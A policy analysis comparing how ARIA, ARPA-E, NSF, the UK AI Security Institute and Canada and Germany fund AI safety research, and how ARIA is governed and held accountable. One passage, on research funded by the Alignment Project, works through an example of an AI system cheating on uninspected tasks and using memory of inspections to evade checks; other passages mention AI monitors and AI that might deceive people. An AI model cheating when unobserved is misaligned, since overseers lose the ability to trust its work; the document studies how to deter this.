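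In practice ARPA-E seldom ended projects early. The National Academies found that only 25 of 440 completed projects, fewer than 6 per cent, had stopped early. On average, budgets grew by $0.2 million and projects ran half a year longer than planned. A red rating didn't usually end a project, and about a third of red projects had improved to yellow or green by the next quarter. Directors seem to have spent more effort rescuing projects than stopping them.

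An earlier article, *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), found that directors' changes to project time and budgets responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term results, even compared with projects that ended up a similar size. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management limits risk. They may be right that directors withdrew from projects that were already failing, but a team that planned three years of work and got two may also have lost the year in which it would have published.

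The invented example shows how much stopping projects early could achieve. Suppose that A and B each cost £1 million, and that the funder can spend any savings equally well elsewhere. Halfway through, a director with perfect foresight stops B if it is going to fail. If B has a 5 per cent chance of success, its average cost falls to £525,000, so its average benefit of 5 is equivalent to 9.5 per £1 million, nearly twice as good as before but still slightly worse than A. If B has a 15 per cent chance, stopping failures halfway raises the benefit from 15 to about 26 per £1 million.

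Good management could therefore nearly make up for a bad choice only if directors had foresight that nobody has. It does more for good choices. ARPA-E ended a small share of its projects early, which suggests that it saved only modest amounts by stopping them, though directors could also save money by shrinking projects. These studies followed individual projects, so they provide little evidence about a decision like ARIA's to cancel a whole track before choosing a winner.

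Active management would be risky if projects depended on the director who chose them. About 70 per cent of ARPA-E projects had at least one change of director, and the National Academies found no link between these changes and whether projects ended early or how they were finally rated. This is encouraging for Safeguarded AI, which changed directors in 2026. But the directors gave the ratings, so a new director with lower standards could hide some of the damage. And if directors can be replaced without harm, the first director's insight may matter less than advocates of programme-led funders assume, at least once projects have begun.

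### Do the successes pay for the mistakes?

DARPA's defenders often cite its early support for the research behind the internet and the Global Positioning System. These enormous successes may well have repaid everything the agency has ever spent, but they are less useful as evidence of how well directors generally choose, because people forget most of the failures.

A director with poor judgement might fund ten separate proposals like B, each with a 5 per cent chance of working. Together they would yield 50 on average, whereas ten proposals like A would yield 100. But there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will work, and that project could make the director's reputation. Judging DARPA fairly would therefore require a list of its failures and an estimate of what other funders would have done with the money.

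ARPA-E has kept better records but is too young to show whether programme directors do better than peer review. The technologies that the National Academies cites as transformational, such as efficient blue light emitters, took decades to have their full impact. Directors who take risks may produce more great successes and more complete failures than a panel, with the same average result. Early counts of papers and patents would barely reflect this difference, even though rare great successes are the main reason to have a programme-led funder.

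A randomised trial would be more informative than any of these studies. A funder could randomly assign half of a set of disputed proposals to a director and choose among the rest by mean review score. It would also have to fund a few of the proposals rejected under each method, to find out whether good projects were being missed. In a paper for Brookings (2023), Azoulay proposed four randomised trials of ways to make NIH peer review more open to risk. But Goldstein and Kearney observe that funders are reluctant to experiment with their own procedures. Goldstein and Kearney also knew of no earlier empirical study, randomised or not, of selection at one expert's discretion.

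The National Academies are conducting a new review of ARPA-E and may recommend whether the agency should continue. The review will cover how ARPA-E measures its short-term and long-term impact. With several more years of finished projects to examine, it could show whether the disputed choices produced any unusually large successes, but it still won't have results from most of the proposals ARPA-E rejected.

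### From batteries to safety theory

None of this research is about AI safety, and a battery is much easier to judge than a theory. In 2010 ARPA-E started a programme on electric-car batteries, with targets that included storing more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram at a cost of $250 or less per kilowatt-hour. A director can measure whether a battery meets these targets. ARIA asked its theory teams for a mathematical language in which people could describe almost any system. A director can check whether they have written one, but it may take years of use to find out whether it makes AI safer.

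The battery programme also spread its risk across teams that tried new anodes, new manufacturing methods and designs without lithium, so one could succeed where another failed. Safeguarded AI's theory teams worked on different problems, but most of the work depended on the same few assumptions, including that people can model the relevant parts of the world well enough.

A programme is more likely to fail completely if its projects all depend on the same assumption. If ten projects are independent and each has a 15 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80 per cent. If all ten depend on a single assumption that has a 15 per cent chance of being true, and all succeed when it is, the chance is only 15 per cent. The average benefit is the same in both cases, but in the second, one error by the director is enough to make every project fail. A panel that picks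 unrelated proposals avoids this risk without having to plan for it.

ARPA-E has a way to find some of the ideas its programme directors miss. According to ExecutiveGov, it holds an open call every three years for ideas outside the directors' programmes, and an official said this had revealed areas "that we had no idea existed". ARIA's opportunity seeds, which paid for work outside Dalrymple's main plan, did something similar on a small scale.

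Time may be the biggest difficulty in applying the ARPA model to mathematics. ARPA-E's projects typically last two or three years. The National Academies cite Manso (2011), who argued that strict rules for ending failed projects suit incremental research, while exploration needs long horizons and tolerance for early failure. Quarterly ratings suit incremental research better. If a theorem takes six years to prove, the first two years may look like failure, and a director who is good at ending failing projects might stop the work.

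Peer review has an advantage here because researchers can compete to renew a grant. Azoulay and Greenblatt's figures imply that even the riskiest tenth of NIH grants were renewed about a third of the time. A programme-led funder can also extend a project, but its programmes have an end date, and the next director may have other priorities.

A third approach is to support people for a long time and let them choose their direction. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared NIH grants with funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity that supports biomedical scientists in this way. They found that the institute's support encouraged more risk-taking, although Azoulay and Greenblatt caution that this doesn't prove that NIH peer review punishes risk. Long-term support might suit someone like Kosoy better than a short project in a larger programme. The funder would still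 have to decide whether she was the right person to back, with very few experts to ask, since only three people fully understood her theory in 2023.

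## How have other public funders taken up safety agendas that began with private money?

ARIA took up guaranteed-safe AI by hiring the person who had proposed it. Most public funders don't work that way, and they have come to support other safety research by different routes. In the United States, a donor helped pay for a peer-reviewed call for proposals. A British government institute pooled public, corporate and philanthropic money. Canada and Germany promised a very large sum to a single nonprofit.

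### A donor helps to pay for peer review

NSF posted its call, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in February 2023, two months after Dalrymple's forum post. A learning-enabled system, such as a self-driving car, is one with a part that learns from data. NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of two years. At each deadline, it would make up to five awards of at most $800,000 over up to three years, and up to four awards of at most $1.5 million over up to four years.

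Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to NSF for the programme. If this was the whole private contribution, and NSF counted it in its $20 million, donors paid a quarter of the cost. Unusually, a private donor gave money to a government agency, which then distributed it as grants.

In return, the donors got some influence over the programme's subject but almost none over who won grants. NSF described the programme as building on the joint goals of all three funders. It wanted researchers to prevent failures such as "competently achieving unintended objectives", a long-standing worry in AI safety. It also ruled out projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better ordinary performance.

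At NSF, three to ten outside experts usually review each proposal, and an official weighs their advice before recommending a decision. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could watch this process and read the reviews with the reviewers' names removed, but NSF alone chose which proposals to fund. The donors' employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support. NSF would share the funded teams' annual and final reports with both donors.

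These rules protected NSF from the suspicion that a donor was buying a public endorsement for its favourite projects. They also meant that Open Philanthropy might pay for research it would not have chosen itself.

The call was surprisingly similar in form to guaranteed-safe AI. Applicants had to define safety precisely for the whole system, state their assumptions about its environment, and provide techniques for establishing how far the system met the definition. These requirements correspond roughly to the specification, world model and verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues described the following year. But NSF doubted that anyone could verify a learned component for every possible input, and suggested basing guarantees on data from "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" environments.

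A simple inequality shows how a guarantee of this kind could work. If no situation is more than *k* times as common in reality as in a simulator, then

chance of failure in reality ≤ *k* × chance of failure in the simulator

Suppose difficult conditions, such as wet nights, make up 5 per cent of real driving but half of simulated driving. Easy conditions make up the other 95 per cent of real driving and the other half of the simulation. If the simulator is otherwise realistic, *k* is 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9. A car that fails on one simulated journey in 10,000 should fail on no more than 1.9 real journeys in 10,000. The real failure rate will be much lower if the failures all happen in difficult conditions, which are ten times rarer on real roads than in the simulation.

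No value of *k* is large enough to make the inequality hold for situations that occur in reality but never in the simulator. NSF wanted better ways to detect these "unknown unknowns" while a system is running. Ammann wants a monitor in Safeguarded AI for the same reason.

The call was less suited to pure theory. Every team had to plan to validate its methods through simulation, prototypes and integration with real learning-enabled systems. NSF would return a proposal for one of the larger awards without review if it included no experiment on a real system. Only universities and certain nonprofits in the United States could apply. Kosoy, whose work was mathematical and whose host organisation was Israeli, would have had no obvious way to get this funding.

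NSF announced eleven awards totalling $10.9 million. Most were for research on robots, vehicles and other systems that learn to act. A Princeton team would develop a monitor that watches a robot continuously and intervenes when necessary. Researchers at Virginia would search for rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, and use them to improve the software.

Some of these projects were close to what ARIA later wanted. Virginia Tech and Berkeley planned to study power systems, and a team from Illinois and South Carolina planned to build a "Data-enabled Simplex". Simplex is an older engineering design with the same kind of backup controller that ARIA's first thesis allowed.

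Only two of the eleven projects were directly about generative AI. Researchers at Harvard aimed to find theoretical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended, in both the near and the long term. A team from UCLA and Illinois aimed to verify and enforce constraints on what such systems generate.

It is hard to tell from the record of awards how much difference the donors made. Many of these projects look as if they could have fitted NSF's usual programmes in robotics or control. Open Philanthropy's $5 million may have drawn $15 million of public money towards safety, or it may have helped pay for work that NSF would have supported anyway.

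NSF has archived the programme, but some of the research will continue. GrantEngine, a commercial grant-listing site, lists an award of up to $400,000, apparently running until July 2027, for tests on small self-driving cars.

The closest thing to a successor is AI FORGE, the planned forum for university research. Granted AI reports that a nonprofit would administer it and that DARPA, NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would govern it jointly. Its projects would last up to a year, compared with up to four years under the earlier call. A year may be enough for an experiment on current AI models, but it is very little time to develop a new theory.

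### A shared fund in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies and tests advanced AI for the British government. Its Alignment Project pays for research on how to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them under human control. Small nonprofits and their donors supported this field for years before governments became interested. The field had no single plan for AISI to adopt or author for it to hire.

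The project started in July 2025 with over £15 million and now has £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its first partners included public bodies such as UKRI, ARIA and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI Safety Institute joined later. The Government of Canada (2025) presented its contribution as a way to make AI safer and to "ensure economic growth".

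OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. This helps pay for work that OpenAI and its rivals need, but it is slightly awkward because AISI tests the companies' models and the companies have an interest in which safety problems receive attention. It is unclear whether the partners have any say in choosing projects. NSF's rule that donors may only observe would be worth copying.

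More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped these applicants improve their plans, their budgets and their explanations of how the research would make a difference. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded.

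About one application in eight reached the shortlist, and about three in five of those won a grant. Whoever drew up the shortlist therefore had more effect on the outcome than the reviewers who read the full proposals.

AISI combines the methods of the two kinds of funder. Its staff worked on proposals with applicants, as a programme director might. Dalrymple, for example, met shortlisted applicants before choosing his theory teams. But AISI let applicants decide what to propose, and the 60 projects, unlike ARIA's theory teams, don't have to produce one thing together. ARIA also backs the Alignment Project, so even a programme-led funder can support alignment research through expert review.

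The Alignment Project supports theoretical research. AISI names mathematics and learning theory among its fields, along with economics and cognitive science. Two of the three projects AISI describes in detail are largely theoretical, even though "actionability" might have counted against research far from practical use.

In one of them, Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and colleagues apply the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. They are interested in "memory design", the choice of what an AI system remembers and forgets.

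Suppose that an AI system does ten tasks, and an inspector secretly checks one of them at random. The system gains 1 point if it cheats on an unchecked task and loses *L* points if it cheats on the checked one. After each task, it can tell whether the inspector was watching. If it remembers this, it can cheat on every task after the inspection without any risk, and no penalty will deter it. If it forgets each task as soon as it is over, the chance of an inspection always looks like one in ten. Cheating then has an expected value of

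0.9 − 0.1*L*

so any penalty above 9 points is enough to deter it. No employer could do this to a human worker. The example assumes that the system responds to penalties as an economist would expect, however, and researchers would have to test that assumption on real AI systems.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying how neural networks are trained. Training uses an optimiser, an algorithm that adjusts the network to reduce its errors. The process is like a ball rolling through a landscape in which height represents error. With standard optimisers, the ball gradually loses energy and settles in a valley, but it is hard to predict which one. In Silverstein and Ganguli's method, Energy Conserving Descent, the ball loses no energy, and its behaviour follows a known probability distribution.

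If the method works on large models, researchers might be able to predict what kind of solution training will find and steer training away from misaligned ones. Steering looks much harder, because researchers who know how likely training is to end in each valley still have to find out which valleys contain misaligned models.

Sixty grants from £27 million would average £450,000. The true average is probably lower, because AISI planned another round for the summer of 2026. A typical project may be larger than ARIA's theory projects, which averaged about £160,000, but much smaller than the biggest NSF awards.

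### Two governments back one nonprofit

One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, ten months after ARIA made him Scientific Director of Safeguarded AI. Mila, the Quebec AI institute he also founded, had incubated it. According to *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026), LawZero's first funding was reportedly US$30 million from donors. In August 2025, LawZero announced a Gates Foundation grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms (LawZero, 2025).

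LawZero wants to build Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In the work AISI supports, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The researchers also train the checker to behave as little like an agent as possible, because a system that pursues its own aims might deceive people. Another component tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it. A model with this component could learn that many people believe a claim without treating the claim as true.

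LawZero hopes that Scientist AI will eventually act as a guardrail for other AI systems. ARIA's abandoned gatekeeper was meant to do a similar job, but LawZero's guardrail would rely on a trained network's judgement instead of a checked guarantee.

Suppose the guardrail blocks any action that it estimates has more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm. If its estimates are right, ten million permitted actions will cause serious harm at most ten times, on average. If the true chances are a hundred times higher than estimated, that average could be a thousand. A proof can also fail badly when its world model is wrong, but people can read the model and look for the mistake. With Scientist AI, they would instead have the system's written reasoning to check, which helps only if it faithfully reflects how the system reached its estimate.

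In Munich on 14 February 2026, the Canadian and German digital ministers signed a declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Five days later, Evan Solomon, the Canadian minister, said that the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Hemmadi reported that LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff but could not yet say how much money it was seeking.

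On 16 September 2026, the Canadian and German governments announced up to C$300 million for LawZero. BetaKit reported that LawZero had "secured" this amount, but LawZero (2026) describes it as a maximum. Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben* reports that Germany will pay half, or €100 million.

The known conditions are mostly about where LawZero operates. Germany's money is for research and development at LawZero's new German site, and LawZero will open an office in Berlin. It will also set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. The governments announced no end date, milestones or terms for ending the funding early, though these may exist in contracts that are not public.

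Ministers seem to have chosen LawZero without an open competition. Their reasons were partly safety and partly national interest. Karsten Wildberger, the German minister, presented Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents that people might be unable to control. Solomon emphasised "sovereign AI capacity", and Mélanie Joly, Canada's industry minister, mentioned good jobs. ARIA had also needed to promise economic benefits for Safeguarded AI, but it changed the programme's purpose to do so, whereas LawZero could keep its own plan and add a second office.

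Wildberger also described Scientist AI as working purely from facts, like an objective scientist. LawZero aims for this, but nobody has yet shown that a frontier AI system can work that way. Thomas Jarzombek, a parliamentary official in Wildberger's ministry, was more cautious. In rbb's *Bundesdigitalministerium* (2026), he played down hopes of simple solutions to the dangers of AI.

LawZero chose to be a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures", in words quoted by BetaKit. Public money on this scale will test that insulation. If the governments pay anything near the maximum, they will probably become LawZero's main funders, which would make this the clearest hand-off from private to public money of the three cases. A laboratory with 200 staff and expensive computers cannot easily refuse its main funders. But LawZero has two governments to please rather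 than one, and neither could change its plans as easily as an ARIA director can redirect a programme.

ARIA had wanted to fund an organisation similar to LawZero with an £18 million grant, which it later cancelled. LawZero opened in the same month as the final competition for that money, but it isn't known whether it applied. Less than a year after Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the competition, Canada and Germany promised far more money for machine-learning research outside the big AI companies.

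Both decisions could be right. Companies already had a reason to develop many of the abilities that Dalrymple wanted. They have less reason to build an AI without goals, because many of their customers want agents that do things for them. The case that companies won't do the work themselves is therefore stronger for LawZero than for ARIA's machine-learning track.

### The four cases side by side

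| | ARIA: Safeguarded AI | NSF: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AISI: Alignment Project | Canada and Germany: LawZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time from first proposal to public money** | About 1.6 years, from the forum post to the choice of the first teams | No single first proposal | No single first proposal | About 1.3 years, from launch to the C$300 million announcement |
| **Sum** | £59 million | $20 million planned, with $5 million from a donor | £27 million, including private money | Up to C$300 million |
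| **Who selects** | Programme director | NSF officials, advised by outside reviewers | AISI, with expert reviewers and a moderation board | Ministers, apparently without a competition |
| **Match with the original agenda** | Close at first, much narrower by 2026 | Loose: a shared subject, but applicants' own projects | Loose: a whole field | Very close: the founder keeps his plan |
| **Duration** | Mid-2024 to the end of 2027 | Two rounds, with grants of up to three or four years | A second round due to open in summer 2026; length of grants not announced | Not announced |
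| **Power to stop** | Strong, and ARIA has used it on two planned stages | Weak in practice once a grant begins | Not announced | Not announced |

Agendas with an identifiable author changed little when public funders adopted them, while the two open calls kept only a subject and let applicants propose the plans. The kind of agenda probably influenced the choice of route at least as much as the route influenced what happened to the agenda, so this difference doesn't show that open calls dilute agendas. "Alignment" was already too broad to give to one person, and a government that wants Scientist AI has only one obvious organisation to fund.

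The time an agenda takes to get public money is no better as a measure of how well a route works. LawZero got public money slightly faster than the Open Agency Architecture, but Bengio already had a Turing Award and an institute, whereas Dalrymple began with a draft on a forum. The dates used are also somewhat arbitrary. Bengio must have had the idea before he launched an organisation to pursue it, and LawZero received a smaller grant from AISI before the C$300 million.

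Timing also matters, because any route might have produced more money in September 2026 than in early 2023. NSF wrote its call three months after ChatGPT's release. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves asking for slower development. On the day of the LawZero announcement, the president of the European Commission said she would invite leading AI companies to discuss it, Unternehmen-Heute reported. Canada also wanted to support a Canadian laboratory, which would not have helped a similar group in another country.

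The four cases are also not independent. ARIA and UKRI both back the Alignment Project, and Canada has supported both that project and LawZero. Bengio had a role in Safeguarded AI and founded LawZero. All four agendas also received public money. We could learn more about which routes are hard to enter from agendas that donors supported and no government wanted, but nobody announces those.

The differences in the funders' power to stop a project are more informative, because they follow from how each funder works. ARIA could abandon an £18 million competition within days of its director's change of mind. NSF's grants give researchers several secure years, and the agency would be unlikely to end a project because AI had made it obsolete in its first year. The two governments backing LawZero have committed a large sum to one organisation and one technical idea. They could probably refuse to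 pay the full C$300 million, but ministers will find it embarrassing to withdraw once the laboratory has hired its staff and built its computers.

LawZero is the only case in which the same research came up for funding through two of these routes. AISI's reviewers funded one of its projects after a competition with more than 800 applications, which is a good sign. But C$300 million is several hundred times the average Alignment Project grant. Approving one project does not mean the reviewers judged whether LawZero can run a laboratory of more than 200 people, or whether Scientist AI deserves more public money than any other approach to safety.

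## Who answers for the choice when one director decides?

No minister chose Safeguarded AI, because politicians meant to stay out of decisions like Dalrymple's. The House of Lords Library's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill*, a briefing for peers, lists "significant autonomy" for programme managers among the aims for the new agency. If the programme wastes its £59 million, officials will therefore have to explain why. By contrast, the Canadian and German ministers who promised money to LawZero can expect voters to ask them about it.

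### What ministers can still do

Under the UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, the minister responsible for ARIA can give it orders only in the interests of national security. Non-executives must outnumber executives on the board, and the minister appoints the chair and nearly all the other non-executives. The chair appoints the executives, and the minister can veto them only on security grounds. Ministers can't abolish ARIA before February 2032, and then only if both Houses of Parliament agree.

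Parliament also allowed ARIA to give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. The agency must "have regard to the desirability" of benefiting the UK through economic growth, innovation or a better quality of life, which obliges it to consider those benefits but not to produce them. It may also spend money abroad. An MP who thought Safeguarded AI a waste of money would therefore find it very hard to show that ARIA had broken the law by funding it.

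ARIA's independence is not fully secure. The *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), made with its then sponsor, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), promises that ARIA, not ministers, will choose its programmes, but it creates no legal powers or duties. Those come from the Act, which lets ministers attach conditions to ARIA's funding and remove its chair on any grounds they think appropriate. A minister who disliked a programme could put heavy pressure on ARIA without giving a formal order, though there is no sign that anyone did this to Safeguarded AI.

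The agreement gives ARIA a lot of freedom in everyday spending. Public bodies normally need approval for anything "novel, contentious or repercussive", but DSIT accepted that research would not need it merely for being novel or contentious. ARIA also needed Treasury approval for only one business case, covering its whole first multi-year budget. Dalrymple had to convince ARIA's leaders, but he didn't need a civil servant outside the agency to approve his programme.

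### What everyone else can see

ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which requires most British public bodies, including UKRI, to answer requests for information. Dominic Cummings, who proposed the agency when he was Boris Johnson's chief adviser, wanted the exemption. Labour, then in opposition, tried and failed to remove it. Kwasi Kwarteng, the minister who introduced the bill to create ARIA, said that MPs would be able to scrutinise the agency's accounts.

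| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The minister | Almost anything they ask for in connection with their role, even if it is confidential | Give orders on national security, set conditions on funding, replace the chair |
| Committees of MPs | The annual report and audited accounts, and evidence from the chief executive | Question, criticise and recommend |
| The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits public bodies for Parliament | ARIA's books, and relevant documents held by the people it funds | Certify the accounts and examine value for money |
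| The public | The names of funded teams (unless national security prevents it), regional spending, and environmental information | Complain, campaign and publish |

People can also ask ARIA's sponsoring department, DSIT, about the agency under freedom of information law. But DSIT can release only what it already holds, and it agreed not to expect more information from ARIA to answer these requests. An outsider can therefore learn that a team won a theory project in Safeguarded AI, but not which applicants it beat or why Dalrymple preferred it.

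ARIA has published its accounts for 2024–25, but an audit can't fill this gap, because even perfect accounts would not show whether a programme was a good bet. Suppose a programme has a one-in-ten chance of success and would be worth fifty times its cost if it succeeded. ARIA should fund it, even though nine times out of ten an auditor will find that it failed. The auditor could more usefully ask whether ARIA assessed the odds carefully beforehand, and whether it stopped paying when the odds changed. ARIA's decision to drop the machine-learning track would probably count in its favour on the second question.

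MPs can question ARIA's leaders directly about their judgement, but the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has no authority to stop ARIA's projects. Ilan Gur, then chief executive, and Matt Clifford, the chair, appeared before the committee in September 2025. Allison Gardner, a Labour member, pressed them on their appetite for risk and asked whether the Economic and Social Research Council, part of UKRI, had the authority to stop ARIA's projects. Gur replied that it did not.

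ARIA could probably manage without its exemption from freedom of information law. The best argument for the exemption is that ARIA is small. It had 53 employees in 2024–25, and answering requests would take up their time. But the law already lets public bodies refuse requests that cost too much or would expose commercial secrets. Outsiders also have good reason to want to examine ARIA's spending, because its budget that year was £276 million, or more than £5 million for each employee.

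### A director who funds his own idea

Dalrymple designed a programme around his own proposal and then chose the teams, some of whom he already knew. DSIT's agreement requires ARIA to have a robust policy on conflicts of interest and to make staff aware of it. Such policies deal mainly with shares, outside jobs and personal relationships. They do little to address a director's attachment to an idea, which isn't a fault at ARIA, since the agency hires directors for their ideas.

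Dalrymple has a good defence against a charge of favouritism. He asked for criticism before he had a budget, most of the theory teams came from universities rather than the organisations around his original plan, and he later gave up much of his own design. But a director who is honestly wrong about an idea will still tend to pick people who share the mistake.

The usual remedy for a conflict is recusal, in which the person with the conflict takes no part in the decision. In a small field nearly everyone has one. Suppose that each expert has worked with a third of the others, at random, and that twenty people apply for money. The chance that a given expert has no ties to any of the applicants is

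(2/3)²⁰ ≈ 0.0003

or about three in ten thousand. A panel of ten can cope, because different members can leave the room for different proposals and six or seven will usually remain. If a programme director leaves the room, it is empty.

ARIA could solve this under existing law. The Act lets it delegate any function to a committee, which may include outsiders. Such a committee could decide on applications from a director's past collaborators and leave the rest to the director. It is unclear whether ARIA did anything similar for Safeguarded AI. The Act also lets ministers make regulations about conflicts of interest, but only for members of the board and its committees. That power does not cover a programme director who sits on neither, even though directors choose the projects.

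### The chair's new job

The best-documented test of ARIA's safeguards concerned its chair, Clifford. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that he intended to work for the AI company Anthropic. According to a letter from McDonald (2026), the science minister, they assessed the conflict and agreed in August that Clifford could stay at ARIA if he took no part in decisions that might benefit his new employer. The job became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, wrote in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that the two roles created a "clear conflict of interest".

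Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. He is staying until 6 November while the government looks for a successor. Until then, ARIA may not agree any partnership with Anthropic and must report to the department every fortnight on how it is using the safeguards. Onwurah was not satisfied, saying that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

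openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) argues that recusal could never have been enough. A chair sees confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy, and leaving a meeting does not make him forget it. The government's answer was to forbid Clifford to use such information for Anthropic's benefit and to tell ARIA not to share sensitive material inappropriately. The second measure is the stronger one, because nobody can easily check the first. But a chair who can't see sensitive information about AI can't properly oversee an agency that spends so much on it.

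Safeguarded AI is one of the programmes affected. ARIA dropped its own machine-learning work because it expected AI companies to do that work, and its cybersecurity teams may spend part of their awards on those companies' models. There is no evidence that Clifford influenced either decision. Dalrymple's account of the cancellation doesn't mention him and appeared nine months before the news about Anthropic. Still, the officials who first let Clifford keep both posts exposed ARIA to a suspicion that is hard to disprove without access to its papers.

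### Whether donors steered public money

People often complain that a few rich donors set the agenda in AI safety. In their view, donors pay for a small group to develop an idea, the state hires one of the group, and public money is then spent on priorities that no voter chose.

The size of the early grants can be used to argue either side. Organisations connected to Dalrymple's plan received about $1.6 million, which would be less than 3 per cent of ARIA's £59 million even if a dollar were worth a pound. A defender of the programme could argue that such small grants, none of them earmarked for the plan, could hardly have secured public funding for it. A critic could argue that their small size is what makes the arrangement so attractive to donors, since roughly £37 of public money followed each dollar.

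It matters more whether donors had any say once ARIA took over, and there is no sign that they did. Any donor who hoped to control the programme would have been disappointed, because ARIA had dropped the gatekeeper by 2026. Donors did help decide which ideas were ready when ARIA was looking for them, but someone always does, and universities and companies have their own interests too.

The law would allow donors much more influence than this. Under the Act, ARIA may accept gifts, take staff on secondment (on loan from another employer), and delegate any function to a member of staff. So a donor's employee could lawfully decide how ARIA spends public money, if ARIA's own policy on conflicts of interest allowed it. NSF's rule that donors may only observe would prevent this.

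Reich thought of a privately funded project as an audition for public support. In this case, ARIA hired the person behind the project and then asked him to help judge whether it deserved that support. ARIA's leaders still had to approve the budget, but they relied heavily on his expertise.

### British money and American companies

Critics have been angrier about companies than about donors. In May 2026 Democracy for Sale and the Guardian reported, after a joint investigation, that £52 million of the £400 million ARIA had allocated over two years, or 13 per cent, had gone to twelve American technology and venture-capital firms (Amin and Wichers, *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*). Three of the firms had set up British arms very shortly before winning their awards.

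A day after it incorporated a British subsidiary, Pillar VC received £10.9 million to run fellowships for AI researchers. Rain Neuromorphics, a company backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, received almost £9 million for work on energy-efficient AI. It is unclear whether Rain is still trading, and ARIA has closed one of Rain's two contracts. The awards that Amin and Wichers describe seem to have come from other parts of ARIA, not from Safeguarded AI.

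ARIA replied that over 80 per cent of its funding goes to teams based in the UK, and that it funds foreign organisations to bring their skills to Britain. Some of the companies supported this. Normal Computing, which set up its British arm three weeks before its £6 million award began, said that ARIA had required it to build an operation in the UK, and claimed to have reinvested about 150 per cent of the award there. A new subsidiary may therefore show that ARIA's conditions worked, but it also makes the 80 per cent figure harder to interpret, because ARIA did not explain whether such a company counts as a team based in the UK.

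Onwurah doubted that such awards meet the Act's aims. They probably meet its wording, which requires very little. A better question is whether Britain gets a fair return, since ARIA does not normally take shares or intellectual property in the companies it funds. The reporters understood that it charges a royalty on inventions sold abroad, but could not find out how this works. Kathleen Fisher, who replaced Gur, said that keeping science firms in the UK is "not only Aria's responsibility", according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026).

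Grant agencies also struggle to secure a good return for taxpayers. The Public Accounts Committee's *UK could be left on sidelines of global tech race* criticises UKRI for being far too cautious about taking stakes in the companies it supports. The weak return may therefore have little to do with who selects the projects.

In their investigation, Amin and Wichers found the payments in ARIA's own published records, but those records did not include the staff's reasons for thinking an American firm would do the work better than a British one.

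### Research that other people object to

A director can also choose a subject that many people think nobody should study. In 2025 ARIA committed £56.8 million to 22 projects on ways to cool the climate, including five small outdoor experiments. One group is trying to thicken Arctic sea ice, and another would spray seawater to make clouds reflect more sunlight. Mark Symes, the programme's director, argued that the climate might soon pass dangerous tipping points, and that models and laboratory work could not replace real-world data.

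The climate scientists Michael Mann and Raymond Pierrehumbert called this kind of research a "dangerous distraction" from cutting emissions. The ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, told Parliament that the programme broke an international moratorium on such experiments. ETC Group (2026) also complains that ARIA's subjects were on "the sci-fi margins" only a few years ago. This complaint is weak, because Parliament created ARIA to fund speculative research. The distraction charge is more serious, because it could be true even if every experiment were safe and well designed. Other researchers, including the atmospheric scientist Daniele Visioni, replied that careful experiments can be done safely and would help prevent reckless use of the technology.

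ARIA set up a committee under the climate scientist Piers Forster to scrutinise the outdoor experiments, and every team has promised to publish its data. ARIA says that the programme is not a step towards using the technology, and that showing that a method fails would be as valuable as showing that it works. These safeguards are useful, but they apply to how the teams do the research, and they came after ARIA had decided that the subject was worth funding.

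The government could have influenced that decision only indirectly. According to DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023), the department added a clause in April 2023 saying that ARIA would have regard to Britain's climate targets, but "without prejudice" to its freedoms.

A grant agency might also have funded research on reflecting sunlight. In April 2025, UKRI's Natural Environment Research Council announced £11 million for research on its possible effects. That money paid for modelling, whereas ARIA also paid for outdoor experiments. The difference fits the view, shared by supporters and critics of directors, that they are bolder than panels, but one comparison can't show that they are.

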